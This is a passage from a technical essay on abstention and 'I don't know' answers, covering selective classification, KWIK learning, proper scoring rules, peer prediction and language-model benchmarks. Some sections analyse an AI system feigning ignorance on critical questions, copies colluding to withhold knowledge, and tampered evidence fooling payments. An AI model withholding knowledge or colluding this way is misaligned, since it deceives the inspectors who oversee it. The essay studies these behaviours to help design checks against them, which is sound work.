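The first abstentions prevent the most errors. Chow proved that the rate at which extra abstentions remove errors equals the threshold c, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. In the table's example, a system that answers everything can avoid about five errors by abstaining on its ten most doubtful questions. Once it answers only 10% of questions, ten more abstentions avoid about half an error. A very low error rate can therefore require many abstentions.

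Chow's rule works only if the system is less confident where it is more often wrong. Calibration doesn't ensure this, and Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* why calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking of cases. The forecaster who gives the 8:10 train the same 20% chance of being late every morning is calibrated but doesn't rank the mornings. Chow's rule would therefore have this forecaster answer every morning or never, depending on c.

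### What a limit on errors leaves out

El-Yaniv and Wiener compare three ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A designer can penalise abstention, as Chow did; fix the coverage and minimise the risk; or cap the selective risk and maximise the coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) addresses the third problem.

Bengio's promise resembles this last approach but doesn't require the predictor to maximise coverage, so a predictor that always abstains satisfies it. A predictor that confirms that 7 is prime and abstains on everything else also satisfies it, with a selective risk of zero.

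A price on abstention removes this loophole. The average cost per question is

c × (1 − coverage) + selective risk × coverage

For the system in the table, with c = 0.2, Chow's rule gives an average loss of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 0.20 for never answering and 0.25 for always answering. But the rule requires someone to choose c, and El-Yaniv and Wiener report that critics consider this hard or impossible in many applications. Researchers have therefore also looked for guarantees that limit abstention directly.

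### Reliable and useful learning

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) study programs that learn a concept from examples and then answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call a learning method reliable if the programs it produces never give a wrong "Yes" or "No". A method whose programs always answer "I don't know" meets this definition, so they add a usefulness condition.

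The probability must be at least 1 − δ that the learned program answers "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of the cases it will meet. If δ and ε are both 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the program answers more than 99% of those cases.

Their example is the American tax definition of a dependant. A teacher breaks it into simpler parts, such as "is under 19 or in college", and teaches each separately with labelled examples. For each part, the program keeps every simple formula that fits the examples. It answers for a new person only if all the remaining formulas for each part agree. The right formula is among them, so an agreed answer must be correct. The program might answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but such cases are rare enough to fit within ε.

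The program can also identify which part of the definition caused an "I don't know", so that people can check that part and the teacher can supply more examples of it.

The guarantee assumes correct labels and new cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples. It also requires a teacher who understands the concept well enough to divide it up. That last requirement is reasonable for tax law, but much less so for the questions that motivate work on eliciting latent knowledge, which people can't answer.

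El-Yaniv and Wiener's system needs no teacher. It keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all these rules agree. If the true rule is among the candidates and the labels contain no errors, the system is never wrong. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage, because when two remaining rules disagree about a case, either might be the true one, and no answer is certain to be right.

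For N candidate rules and m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − [N × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / m

With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, coverage is at least 92.6%. With 10,000 examples it is at least 99.3%.

In this setting, "I don't know" means that the data leave the question open, which an inspector with the same data could check. When the candidate rules are straight lines that separate two kinds of points, El-Yaniv and Wiener's method adds the disputed point to the data, once with each label, and tests whether a line can still separate the two kinds. The abstention was justified if both tests succeed, but if only one does, the data determined the answer. Nobody has a comparably simple test for a large neural network.

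The bound above doesn't cover infinite sets of rules, such as the set of all straight lines. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many examples the system has seen, for almost any new point there is a line that fits all the examples but puts the new point on the wrong side, so a system that guarantees zero errors must abstain practically always. They obtain useful coverage for easier data, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. Their paper *Agnostic Selective Classification* extends the approach to noisy data. Under some conditions, a system can match the best rule available to it while abstaining on a region that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

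### Counting each "I don't know"

Limiting abstention to a share of future cases is meaningful only if future cases resemble past ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose every question. The learner must keep its total number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed bound, and the probability that even one of its other answers in the whole run is inaccurate may not exceed δ.

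They illustrate this with a bar that has one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is present and the peacemaker is not. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know which regulars these are. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. The learner makes a prediction only if every pair that fits the evenings so far would lead to the same outcome. Suppose three regulars are in the bar on the first evening. Some pairs would lead to a fight and others wouldn't, so the learner answers "I don't know". If a fight follows, the troublemaker must be one of the three and the peacemaker one of the seven who stayed away, which leaves 21 pairs.

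Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one of the 90 candidate pairs, so the learner can say it at most 89 times, even though the regulars can form 1,024 different groups. In general, the bound is one less than the number of candidate rules. Li and colleagues also give a bound for learning a probability. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.05, with a 5% chance of failure, the learner needs to abstain at most 738 times.

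The bound depends on the learner being told the right answer after every "I don't know". A bar owner gets that answer by the end of the evening. But if people cancel a plan because a system answered "unknown", they may never learn whether it would have caused harm. The system could then abstain on the same kind of plan every week, and no fixed limit on abstentions would hold.

Forbidding all errors can also make the number of abstentions very large. For example, a lock with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 combinations, and only one opens it. A learner that has to predict whether each combination works, and may never be wrong, must answer "I don't know" to each new one until the working combination comes up, which could take 1,048,575 abstentions. A learner that may make one mistake can answer "this won't open the lock" to each new combination and be wrong only once.

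Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, generalize this observation by showing that a learner with N candidate rules, allowed at most k mistakes, needs no more than (k + 1) × N<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> abstentions. The table applies this bound to a million rules. Its first row uses the slightly tighter bound from Li and colleagues, and its last row uses the fact that a learner which always follows the majority of surviving rules halves their number with each mistake.

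| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner gives the majority's answer if fewer than 1,000 surviving rules disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before the mistake. Fewer than 1,000 rules survive the mistake, so the learner abstains fewer than 1,000 times after it.

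Epistemic caution allows a small share of unfounded confident answers, so it could be combined with a much stricter limit on abstention than a guarantee of no errors could. However, these are worst-case bounds, and the general method must track every candidate rule. Sayedi and colleagues found fast versions only for particular kinds of rules.

### Excusing some abstentions

A doctor who declines to diagnose a patient with bizarre symptoms seems more reasonable than one who declines to diagnose a cold. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, build this difference into the score. A learner receives T questions, most or all of which an adversary may have planted. The rest come from a fixed distribution. The learner's error is

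wrong answers + abstentions on questions the adversary did not plant

Abstaining on a planted question carries no penalty, but the learner never finds out which questions were planted. It does learn the right answer after every question.

Goel and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the distribution of genuine questions, its total error grows no faster than d² × log T, where T is the number of questions. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination, so d is 1 for rules of the form "valves fail above a certain pressure". This is a strong result because the bound grows only logarithmically with T, so going from a thousand questions to a million only doubles it.

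*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) drops the strong assumption that the learner knows the distribution in advance, but its guarantees are considerably weaker. Against an adversary who plans all the planted questions in advance, its algorithm can keep both wrong answers and wrongful abstentions to roughly T<sup>3/4</sup>, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on d. The paper also proves that some trade-off is unavoidable. Even for certain rules with d = 1, whatever method a learner uses, some adversary can force an average of at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions over a million questions.

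Yu and Blanchard also consider a learner that sees the right answer only when it makes a prediction, and obtain similar guarantees. This setting is closer to the case of the cancelled plan, where abstaining prevents anyone from learning the truth.

To apply such a score, an inspector needs to know which questions were genuine. In a mathematical model, the adversary's choices determine this. In practice, a system could justify abstaining on an inconvenient question by classifying it as suspicious, and the inspector would need an independent reason to reject that classification.

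### Thresholds for language models

For language models, researchers usually set a threshold on some measure of confidence and plot selective risk against coverage. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, did this with six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Their software splits each claim into conditions, and a separate model checks them against sentences of evidence. The system abstains if the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts any essential condition. The six models differed only modestly in accuracy, but abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage.

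Abdaljalil and colleagues penalise wrongly supporting a claim most heavily, wrongly rejecting one less, and abstaining not at all. Under these penalties alone, a system that never answered would be optimal, so their stated goal is to minimise selective risk subject to a separate requirement on coverage.

Conformal methods choose the threshold to give a statistical guarantee. Suppose developers want the model to answer at most 2% of all questions wrongly, and they have 999 questions with known answers. They pick the lowest threshold at which the model answers no more than 19 of these wrongly. If new questions come from the same source, the expected share of wrong answers is then at most (19 + 1) / 1,000, or 2%. Like Bengio's promise, this guarantee limits errors but not abstentions, so it holds however bad the model is, because a worse model abstains more. A model that was right 70% of the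 time when forced to answer, with confidence scores unrelated to its accuracy, could answer only about 7% of questions within the 2% limit.

### Silence on the questions that matter

Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions are critical to whether a dangerous plan goes ahead, and a system abstains on exactly those and answers the rest correctly. Its coverage is 98%. It would meet Rivest and Sloan's usefulness condition for ε = 0.03 and stay within Li and colleagues' bound of 209 abstentions for a bar with 15 regulars.

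If the predictor abstained on the same number of questions chosen at random, it would leave only about 4 of the critical questions unanswered. An inspector who knew which questions were critical would see the difference immediately.

One remedy is to give critical questions more weight. If each counts as much as 50 ordinary questions, the system's weighted coverage is 9,800 / (9,800 + 200 × 50), or about 49%. Another is to require, say, 95% coverage within each of several named groups of questions. If "questions about dangerous plans" is one of the groups, the system fails because its coverage there is zero.

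Both remedies need somebody to identify the critical questions. Suppose an inspector sorts the 10,000 questions by subject into 100 groups of 100, and each group contains two critical questions. The system can abstain on all 200 critical questions and still have 98% coverage in every group. Smaller groups reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In a group of 20, a 95% coverage requirement still allows one abstention, which could be on the group's only critical question.

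An inspector cannot demand high coverage in every possible group of questions. The questions on which a system abstains are themselves a group, and the system's coverage of that group is zero, so any system that ever abstains would fail. The requirement makes sense only for a limited list of groups that the inspector can define without looking at the system's answers.

Even a sensible list can conflict with honesty. Suppose the evidence about dangerous plans is poor, and the posterior for every statement in that group is 0.7. A perfect predictor that has to answer 95% of them will get about 30% of its answers wrong, and if its selective risk may not exceed 5%, it can't reliably answer any. A coverage requirement that ignores the evidence would penalize this predictor for being honest. The mirror-image property avoids the problem by comparing each abstention with the posterior, but an inspector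 rarely knows the posterior.

### Unequal abstention between groups of people

A predictor can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that uncertain predictions are more common for under-represented groups. It also cites evidence that abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and may lower accuracy for the groups that already had the worst predictions.

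Overall coverage can hide a gap between groups. If a lender's model abstains on 5% of 900 applicants from a large group and 40% of 100 applicants from a small one, it abstains 85 times in all. Its coverage is 91.5% overall, but only 60% for the small group.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound shows how a shortage of data can produce this without anyone intending it. Suppose a lender has to learn a separate rule for each group from 100 candidate rules, using data with no errors. The bound guarantees 99.3% coverage for a group with 10,000 past borrowers, but only 26% for a group with 100. Some of the extra uncertainty may instead be a modelling error. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated within a group, so that it gives uncertain predictions where the evidence supports a clearer answer. Rabanser shows that uncertainty can be manipulated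 without much loss of accuracy, so a company could also create it deliberately.

Sargeant and colleagues applied British law to abstention in two hypothetical cases, one about consumer credit and one about the risk of reoffending. When the model abstains, a person decides without seeing its prediction. In the credit case, applicants from poorly represented groups would more often face a slower manual review whose outcome depends on the individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

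They prefer "selective friction", in which the person always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain. They consider this easier to defend legally but leave open whether it would improve decisions, since people often rely too much on a model's recommendations. A flag withholds less knowledge than abstention because it accompanies the prediction instead of replacing it. A loan officer who sees "62% likely to repay, uncertain" knows more than one who sees nothing, although the flag doesn't reveal any knowledge the model left out of its prediction.

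## Scoring forecasters who may decline to answer

A limit on the number of abstentions still lets a system choose which questions to skip. An alternative is to score every response, including "I don't know", so that a forecaster expects the highest score from the response that matches their belief. The score can be converted to money for a human forecaster or used as a reward for a model in training.

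### Why a truthful forecast earns the most

Suppose a railway pays a forecaster to state the probability r that the 8:10 will be late. Let x be 1 if the train turns out to be late and 0 if it is punctual. The railway pays

1 − (r − x)²

A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 and says so gets 0.96 if the train is late and 0.36 if it isn't, or 0.84 on average. Exaggerating to 0.95 would bring 0.8175 on average, and retreating to 0.5 would bring 0.75. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

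1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²

The expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports their true probability (r = p), so the payment is a proper scoring rule.

Each possible report is a straight line on a graph of expected payment against the forecaster's belief. The line for a report of 0.8 runs from 0.36 at belief 0 to 0.96 at belief 1. The highest line at each belief traces a U-shaped curve, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which falls from 1 at either end to 0.75 in the middle. The line for 0.8 touches this curve at 0.8 and lies below it everywhere else, so 0.8 is the best report only for a forecaster whose belief is 0.8.

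A curve is convex if it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, credit Leonard Savage with showing in 1971 that every proper scoring rule for a finite set of outcomes comes from a convex curve. The curve may have straight stretches, and along each one a single report is best for a range of beliefs, so that report can be "I don't know".

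### Adding a payment for "I don't know"

A fixed score for abstaining adds a horizontal line to the graph of expected score against belief. The higher of this line and the original curve at each belief also forms a convex curve, so a forecaster who answers still does best by reporting their true belief. The forecaster abstains wherever the line is above the original curve.

The simplest version pays 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A forecaster whose best answer has probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) from giving it. This is more than 0 when p(1 + λ) > λ, so answering pays if

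p > λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with a penalty of 1 / (1 + λ) for abstaining.

With squared-error loss, the forecaster states a probability r and loses (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A truthful forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects to lose p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Suppose abstaining carries a fixed loss of 0.09. The forecaster then does better by answering only when p(1 − p) < 0.09, which means p is below 0.1 or above 0.9. This reproduces a confidence classifier with those thresholds. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 need an abstention loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

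A pharmacy might want unequal thresholds, answering "safe" only when the chance of a dangerous interaction is below 1% and "dangerous" only when it is above 90%. It can get them by making the penalty for abstaining depend on the outcome. For thresholds u and v, the penalty should be uv if the event doesn't occur and (1 − u)(1 − v) if it does. Here the penalty is 0.009 if the drugs are safe together and 0.099, eleven times as large, if they aren't. At a belief of 1%, the expected penalty for abstaining is 0.99 × 0.009 + 0.01 × 0.099 = 0.0099, which equals 0.01 × 0.99, the expected loss from answering.

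Some payers can't impose penalties. For example, customers on online data-labeling platforms can pay workers but not fine them. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) gives a rule for this case. The customer hides a few questions with known answers among the others and bases the worker's pay on those. Suppose there are three such questions, the most a worker can earn is $1, and the customer wants an answer only when the worker is more than 80% confident. The worker starts with 51.2 cents. Each right answer multiplies the amount by 1.25, each wrong answer reduces it to zero, and a skipped question leaves it unchanged. Answering with confidence p multiplies the expected amount by 1.25p, which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.8.

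Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule gives the right incentives and also pays the minimum to a worker whose attempted answers to the known questions are all wrong. No rule can meet a slightly stronger version of the second requirement. In experiments with over 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly for the same or lower cost. But the rule also pays for unhelpful abstention, since a worker who skips every question still earns the 51.2 cents.

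### Which responses payments can make truthful

A questioner might ask for only one feature of a forecaster's beliefs. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who doesn't need a full probability distribution over tomorrow's rainfall. A feature is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the forecaster reason to report it truthfully. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) were among the first to ask in general which features are elicitable.

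Lambert and Shoham (2009) answered the question for multiple choice. Each permitted response covers a set of beliefs, called a cell, and the cells divide up all the beliefs a forecaster might hold. A confidence classifier with thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9 has three cells, one for each answer. Under the payments derived above, a forecaster in any of the three cells maximizes their expected payment by answering truthfully, so "I don't know" can be elicited in the same way as the other two answers.

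Every cell must be convex, which for a single probability means an unbroken interval. The expected payment for each response is linear in the forecaster's belief, so the difference between the expected payments for two responses is also linear. If one response is at least as good as another at two beliefs, it is therefore at least as good at every belief in between.

This means an inspector who wants truthful replies has to ask a system for its answer along with its claim to know it. If the inspector asks only whether the system knows if the valve will fail, "I know" should cover beliefs below 0.1 and above 0.9, and "I don't know" should cover the range between. But if "I know" has the highest expected payment at 0.05 and at 0.95, its expected payment at 0.5 is at least as high as that of "I don't know", so no payment based on whether the valve fails can make the reply truthful in all three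 ranges. Frongillo and Kash note that earlier researchers used the same convexity argument to show that variance, a measure of uncertainty, is not elicitable.

With three or more possible outcomes, convex cells are necessary but not sufficient. The exact condition is that the cells form a power diagram, as also stated in a seminar abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*. In a power diagram, each response has a site, which is a point in the space of beliefs, and a weight, which enlarges or shrinks its cell. Each belief belongs to the response with the smallest squared distance from site to belief, minus the weight. These are the divisions that arise when each response has its own table of payments and the forecaster picks the response with the highest expected payment.

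Suppose a train delay has three possible causes, and the railway pays a forecaster 1 for naming the right one, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for answering "I don't know". To maximize the expected payment, the forecaster should name a cause only if they think its probability is above 80%, and otherwise answer "I don't know". The four possible answers divide the forecaster's beliefs into four cells, which form a power diagram because each cell contains the beliefs for which one answer has the highest expected payment.

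The railway might want the forecaster to abstain when entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, is above some limit. It can't get this from the same four responses, because the boundary would be curved and finitely many payment tables can produce only straight ones. It could instead ask for all three probabilities and charge the forecaster the log loss, or a fixed amount for abstaining. The expected log loss of a truthful forecast is its entropy, so the forecaster would abstain exactly when entropy exceeded that amount.

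### When silence earns something elsewhere

All these derivations assume that the forecaster cares only about the payments. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a valve will fail, and the valve's maker wants that kept quiet. Under the simple rule, predicting failure pays 0.95 − 0.05λ more on average than abstaining. The table compares this difference with the cost of confidently giving the opposite answer.

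| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence above which answering pays | Cost of a false "I don't know" | Cost of the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 18.00 |

A bribe of 0.60 wouldn't be enough to make this forecaster abstain at λ = 3, but it would at λ = 9. A harsher penalty for error increases the expected loss from a confident lie but reduces what the forecaster gives up by abstaining. Raising λ to protect users from confident falsehoods therefore gives a forecaster with an outside stake more reason to feign ignorance. The three-way rule with squared error has the same weakness. A forecaster who is certain the valve will fail loses 1 by reporting zero probability of failure, but only 0.09 by abstaining.

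Scaling up all the payments by the same factor helps. If the railway paid 10, −90 and 0, the threshold would stay at 90% and the false "I don't know" would cost 5. But scaling can't help with a forecaster right at the threshold, because answering and abstaining have the same expected payment, so even the smallest outside stake determines the choice.

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied forecasters who care what people do with their forecasts. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 40%, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 35%, and the mayor pays by the squared-error rule. Raising the forecast to just over 40% costs the forecaster only about 0.05²,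 or 0.0025, so a kickback of 0.01 is more than enough to make it profitable.

Boutilier's solution is for the mayor to compensate the forecaster with a payment that, combined with the forecaster's own interest in the decision, produces a proper scoring rule. In the example, the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra 0.01 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold beforehand, as long as she can check the decision afterwards.

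The same idea works for abstention if the designer knows the forecaster's outside stake. With λ = 3 and an outside gain of 0.5 from silence, the forecaster answers only when its confidence is above 87.5%, instead of 75%. Adding 0.5 to the score for any answer restores the 75% threshold. But if the designer mistakenly adds this bonus for a forecaster with no outside stake, the threshold falls to 62.5%, and the forecaster gives answers it should have withheld.

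Boutilier shows that a decision-maker who is unsure of the forecaster's stake in her decision can't in general ensure truthful reports. She can still bound how much the forecaster gains by misreporting, how far the report strays from the forecaster's belief, and how much worse her decision becomes. These bounds are tighter if the curve of expected scores bends sharply near the point where her decision changes, because a small misreport there then lowers the forecaster's expected score more. The bounds require a known limit on the forecaster's stake. Nobody knows such a limit for an AI system that may have a hidden goal, so its designer can only discourage false silence, for instance with spot checks and penalties.

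### Effort and risk

A payment for abstaining makes it easier for forecasters to skip research. Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident and could reach 95% by investigating. Without investigating, the forecaster does best to say "I don't know", which pays 0. Investigating is therefore worth 0.80 if the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 3, and 0.50 if λ is 9. If investigating costs 0.60, the forecaster will do it when λ is 3 but not when λ is 9. In the second case, the forecaster sincerely says "I don't know" but would have investigated and answered under a different payment rule.

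Liu and Saona looked for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, the rule with λ = 3 pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining. Investigating raises the expected payment from 0.75 to 0.95, a gain of 0.20. Without a separate payment for abstaining, investigating would raise it from 0.50 to 0.95, a gain of 0.45.

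This conflict is general. Liu and Saona proved that for a yes-or-no question, the strongest incentive can always come from a rule that pays based only on whether the report is above or below the forecaster's starting belief. Such a rule has no separate payment for reports in the middle, so a designer who wants honest abstentions must accept less effort from the forecaster or pay more overall. A chapter of Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares proper scoring rules by how well they reward precise forecasts, since properness alone doesn't make a rule good at this.

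Risk aversion also encourages forecasters to stay silent. In Liu and Saona's example, an investor pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (r − x)²] for reporting a probability r that a project will succeed, where x is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5 to get the certain 75, and the investor won't learn the analyst's useful opinion.

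"I don't know" offers the same refuge, because its payment never varies. Economists often describe risk aversion with the utility function −e<sup>−θz</sup>, where z is the payment and a larger θ means more aversion. Under the simple rule with λ = 3, such a forecaster answers only if

p > (e<sup>3θ</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>3θ</sup> − e<sup>−θ</sup>)

The designer intended a threshold of 75%, but it becomes 90% at θ = 0.5 and 97% at θ = 1. A forecaster who knows the answer by the designer's standard still says "I don't know", even with no hidden agenda.

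If the designer knows θ, adjusting the payments can restore the threshold, but this is unlikely to work if θ is unknown. Liu and Saona proved that a rule that is proper at every degree of risk aversion can reveal at most which side of 50% a belief is on, apart from some freedom in paying for reports of complete certainty. Such a rule therefore can't reserve a middle range of beliefs for "I don't know".

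They also report a way round this from Nicolas Lambert's 2011 work, which is to pay forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize. A right answer could win the prize for certain, a wrong answer could win nothing, and "I don't know" could win it with 75% probability. Anybody who prefers a better chance of the prize will then answer only when more than 75% sure, however much they dislike risk. Training that maximises average reward also avoids the problem, because its objective is already risk-neutral.

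### When the belief is a range

A forecaster may have no single probability to report. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a meteorologist who can say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%, because the data and models are limited.

Suppose an engineer thinks a new kind of valve has between a 60% and a 98% chance of failing, and the payments use λ = 3. The expected payment for answering "it will fail" is 0.92 if the true chance is 98%, and −0.60 if it is 60%. Neither answering nor abstaining is better across the whole range, so the payments don't determine what the engineer should do. An engineer who plans for the worst case abstains, while one who uses the middle of the range, 79%, answers. Both have the same belief, and it's hard to call either response false.

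Singh and colleagues trace earlier impossibility results about scoring such forecasts to this indecision. They propose that the person using the forecast help resolve it by explaining how they turn a range of probabilities into a decision, such as by averaging or by preparing for the worst. But a forecaster who knows the exact method can tailor the report to it. For example, if the user will consider only the lowest probability, the forecaster has no reason to get the highest one right.

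The decision-maker reveals only the probability of each method, and the scoring rule draws one at random. Roughly, if either end of the range might count, the forecaster has reason to report both truthfully. Singh and colleagues prove that a randomised rule of this kind can make the truthful report the single best one.

A probability range also distinguishes two states that "I don't know" does not. An engineer who has tested thousands of valves and found that half fail would give a narrow range around 50%. Someone who has never seen one of these valves might give a range from 0% to 100%. A confidence classifier returns "unknown" for both, although more testing would help only the second person.

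### When nobody learns the answer

A forecast about a cancelled plan cannot be scored because the plan has no outcome. Frongillo and Kash review a method for scoring forecasts about decisions that may not happen. The decision-maker takes each option with at least some small probability and divides the outcome-dependent part of the score by the probability of taking that option. If plans that would otherwise be cancelled went ahead 1% of the time, that part of the score would be multiplied by 100 when they did. This preserves the incentive to report truthfully, but it requires carrying out one in a hundred of the plans that the system rated too dangerous or uncertain to clear.

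When the answer can't be observed, forecasters can sometimes be scored against related data instead. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) consider a regulator who wants to know what fraction of patients a drug helps. The drug company has studied this but might lie. The regulator can run a small trial and pay the company according to the results. A trial on one patient is enough to elicit the company's average estimate, even though it is far too small to estimate the fraction itself. With two patients, the regulator can also elicit the variance. No finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median or the most likely value.

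Two observations can reveal whether an expert knows the answer, which a single outcome could not. Suppose one engineer is certain that half of all valves in a batch are defective. Another thinks that either all are defective or none are, with equal odds. Both give a 50% chance that a randomly chosen valve is defective, so payments based on one valve can't distinguish them. But the first expects two randomly chosen valves to match half the time, while the second expects them to match always. Azrieli and colleagues prove more generally that if each possible value of the unknown quantity would produce a different pattern of data, two independent observations are enough to elicit whether the expert is certain of the value and, if so, what it is.

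The data have to be trustworthy, and the payer has to know how they relate to the truth. Footage from the SmartVault's camera is normally good evidence about the diamond. After tampering, payments based on the footage would reward predicting what the camera shows rather than the state of the diamond.

If there are no trustworthy data, the payer can compare experts with each other. The basic method is peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Frongillo and Witkowski proved that the simplest peer prediction mechanisms are also equivalent to power diagrams. The cells here divide up beliefs about what a peer will report, so a response can be truthful only if the people who should give it expect different reports from their peers than everyone else does.

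Paying forecasters for agreeing with each other can discourage anyone who knows more than the others from giving their real answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert paid for agreement may say Florida because the others will. If "I don't know" is an option, an expert who expects everyone else to choose it has the same reason to choose it instead of Maine.

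Scoring by agreement can also favour shallow work. In another example, students grade essays. Checking length always gives the same result, though length is unrelated to quality. Checking grammar gives a result that matches the real quality of the writing 90% of the time, and reading carefully detects whether the content is good 70% of the time. Two students who judge by length therefore always agree, while two who check grammar agree 82% of the time and two who read carefully agree only 58% of the time.

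Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying more for information that is harder to obtain. They assume that experts know what less expert people believe, just as someone who knows about Maine also knows that most people will say Florida. Graders can then report both their own assessment and the one a hasty grader would give. The payer has to know which kinds of information are more valuable, or learn this from many tasks.

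Another approach rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. If they predict that 5% will say Maine and 20% do, Maine scores well despite being a minority view. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) uses a related method that pays people partly for their own performance on a second task, such as predicting others' answers, and partly for the performance on that task of those who gave the same answer to the main question.

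*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments that tested the truth serum on claims to knowledge. Participants said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. But invented items can't be used to detect somebody who recognises a real brand and denies it.

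Comparing copies of one AI system would be harder still, because the copies may share both their knowledge and their reasons for hiding it. Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information to measure how much one report reveals about another; it is zero when the reports are unrelated. If payment were based on this measure, copies that answered "unknown" to everything would earn nothing, but they could still earn something by answering "unknown" whenever a question concerned the plant's valves, since each copy's "unknown" would help predict the others' answers. A payer who saw only their answers couldn't tell whether the copies all lacked the same knowledge or were all withholding it.

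## Training language models to abstain

Developers and researchers have used the scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know" in three ways with language models: to score tests, as an instruction in the prompt and as a reward in training. It is fairly easy to make a model abstain more often this way, but harder to tell whether it is abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a model that has to answer everything gets 60 questions out of 100 right, and new training leads it to abstain on 40. If those are the 40 it would have got wrong, its errors disappear and users lose no right answers. If it picks them at random, it withholds about 24 right answers, and about 40% of the answers it still gives are wrong.

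### How benchmarks count silence

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "No comment" to every question. The test also scores informativeness, because the truthfulness score alone would not expose such a model.

Most of the benchmarks developers now compete on have the opposite fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten influential ones in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination (a plausible falsehood). When a benchmark grades answers only as right or wrong, a guess can't score worse than an abstention,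 so developers who pick models by accuracy will tend to pick ones that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and did not answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

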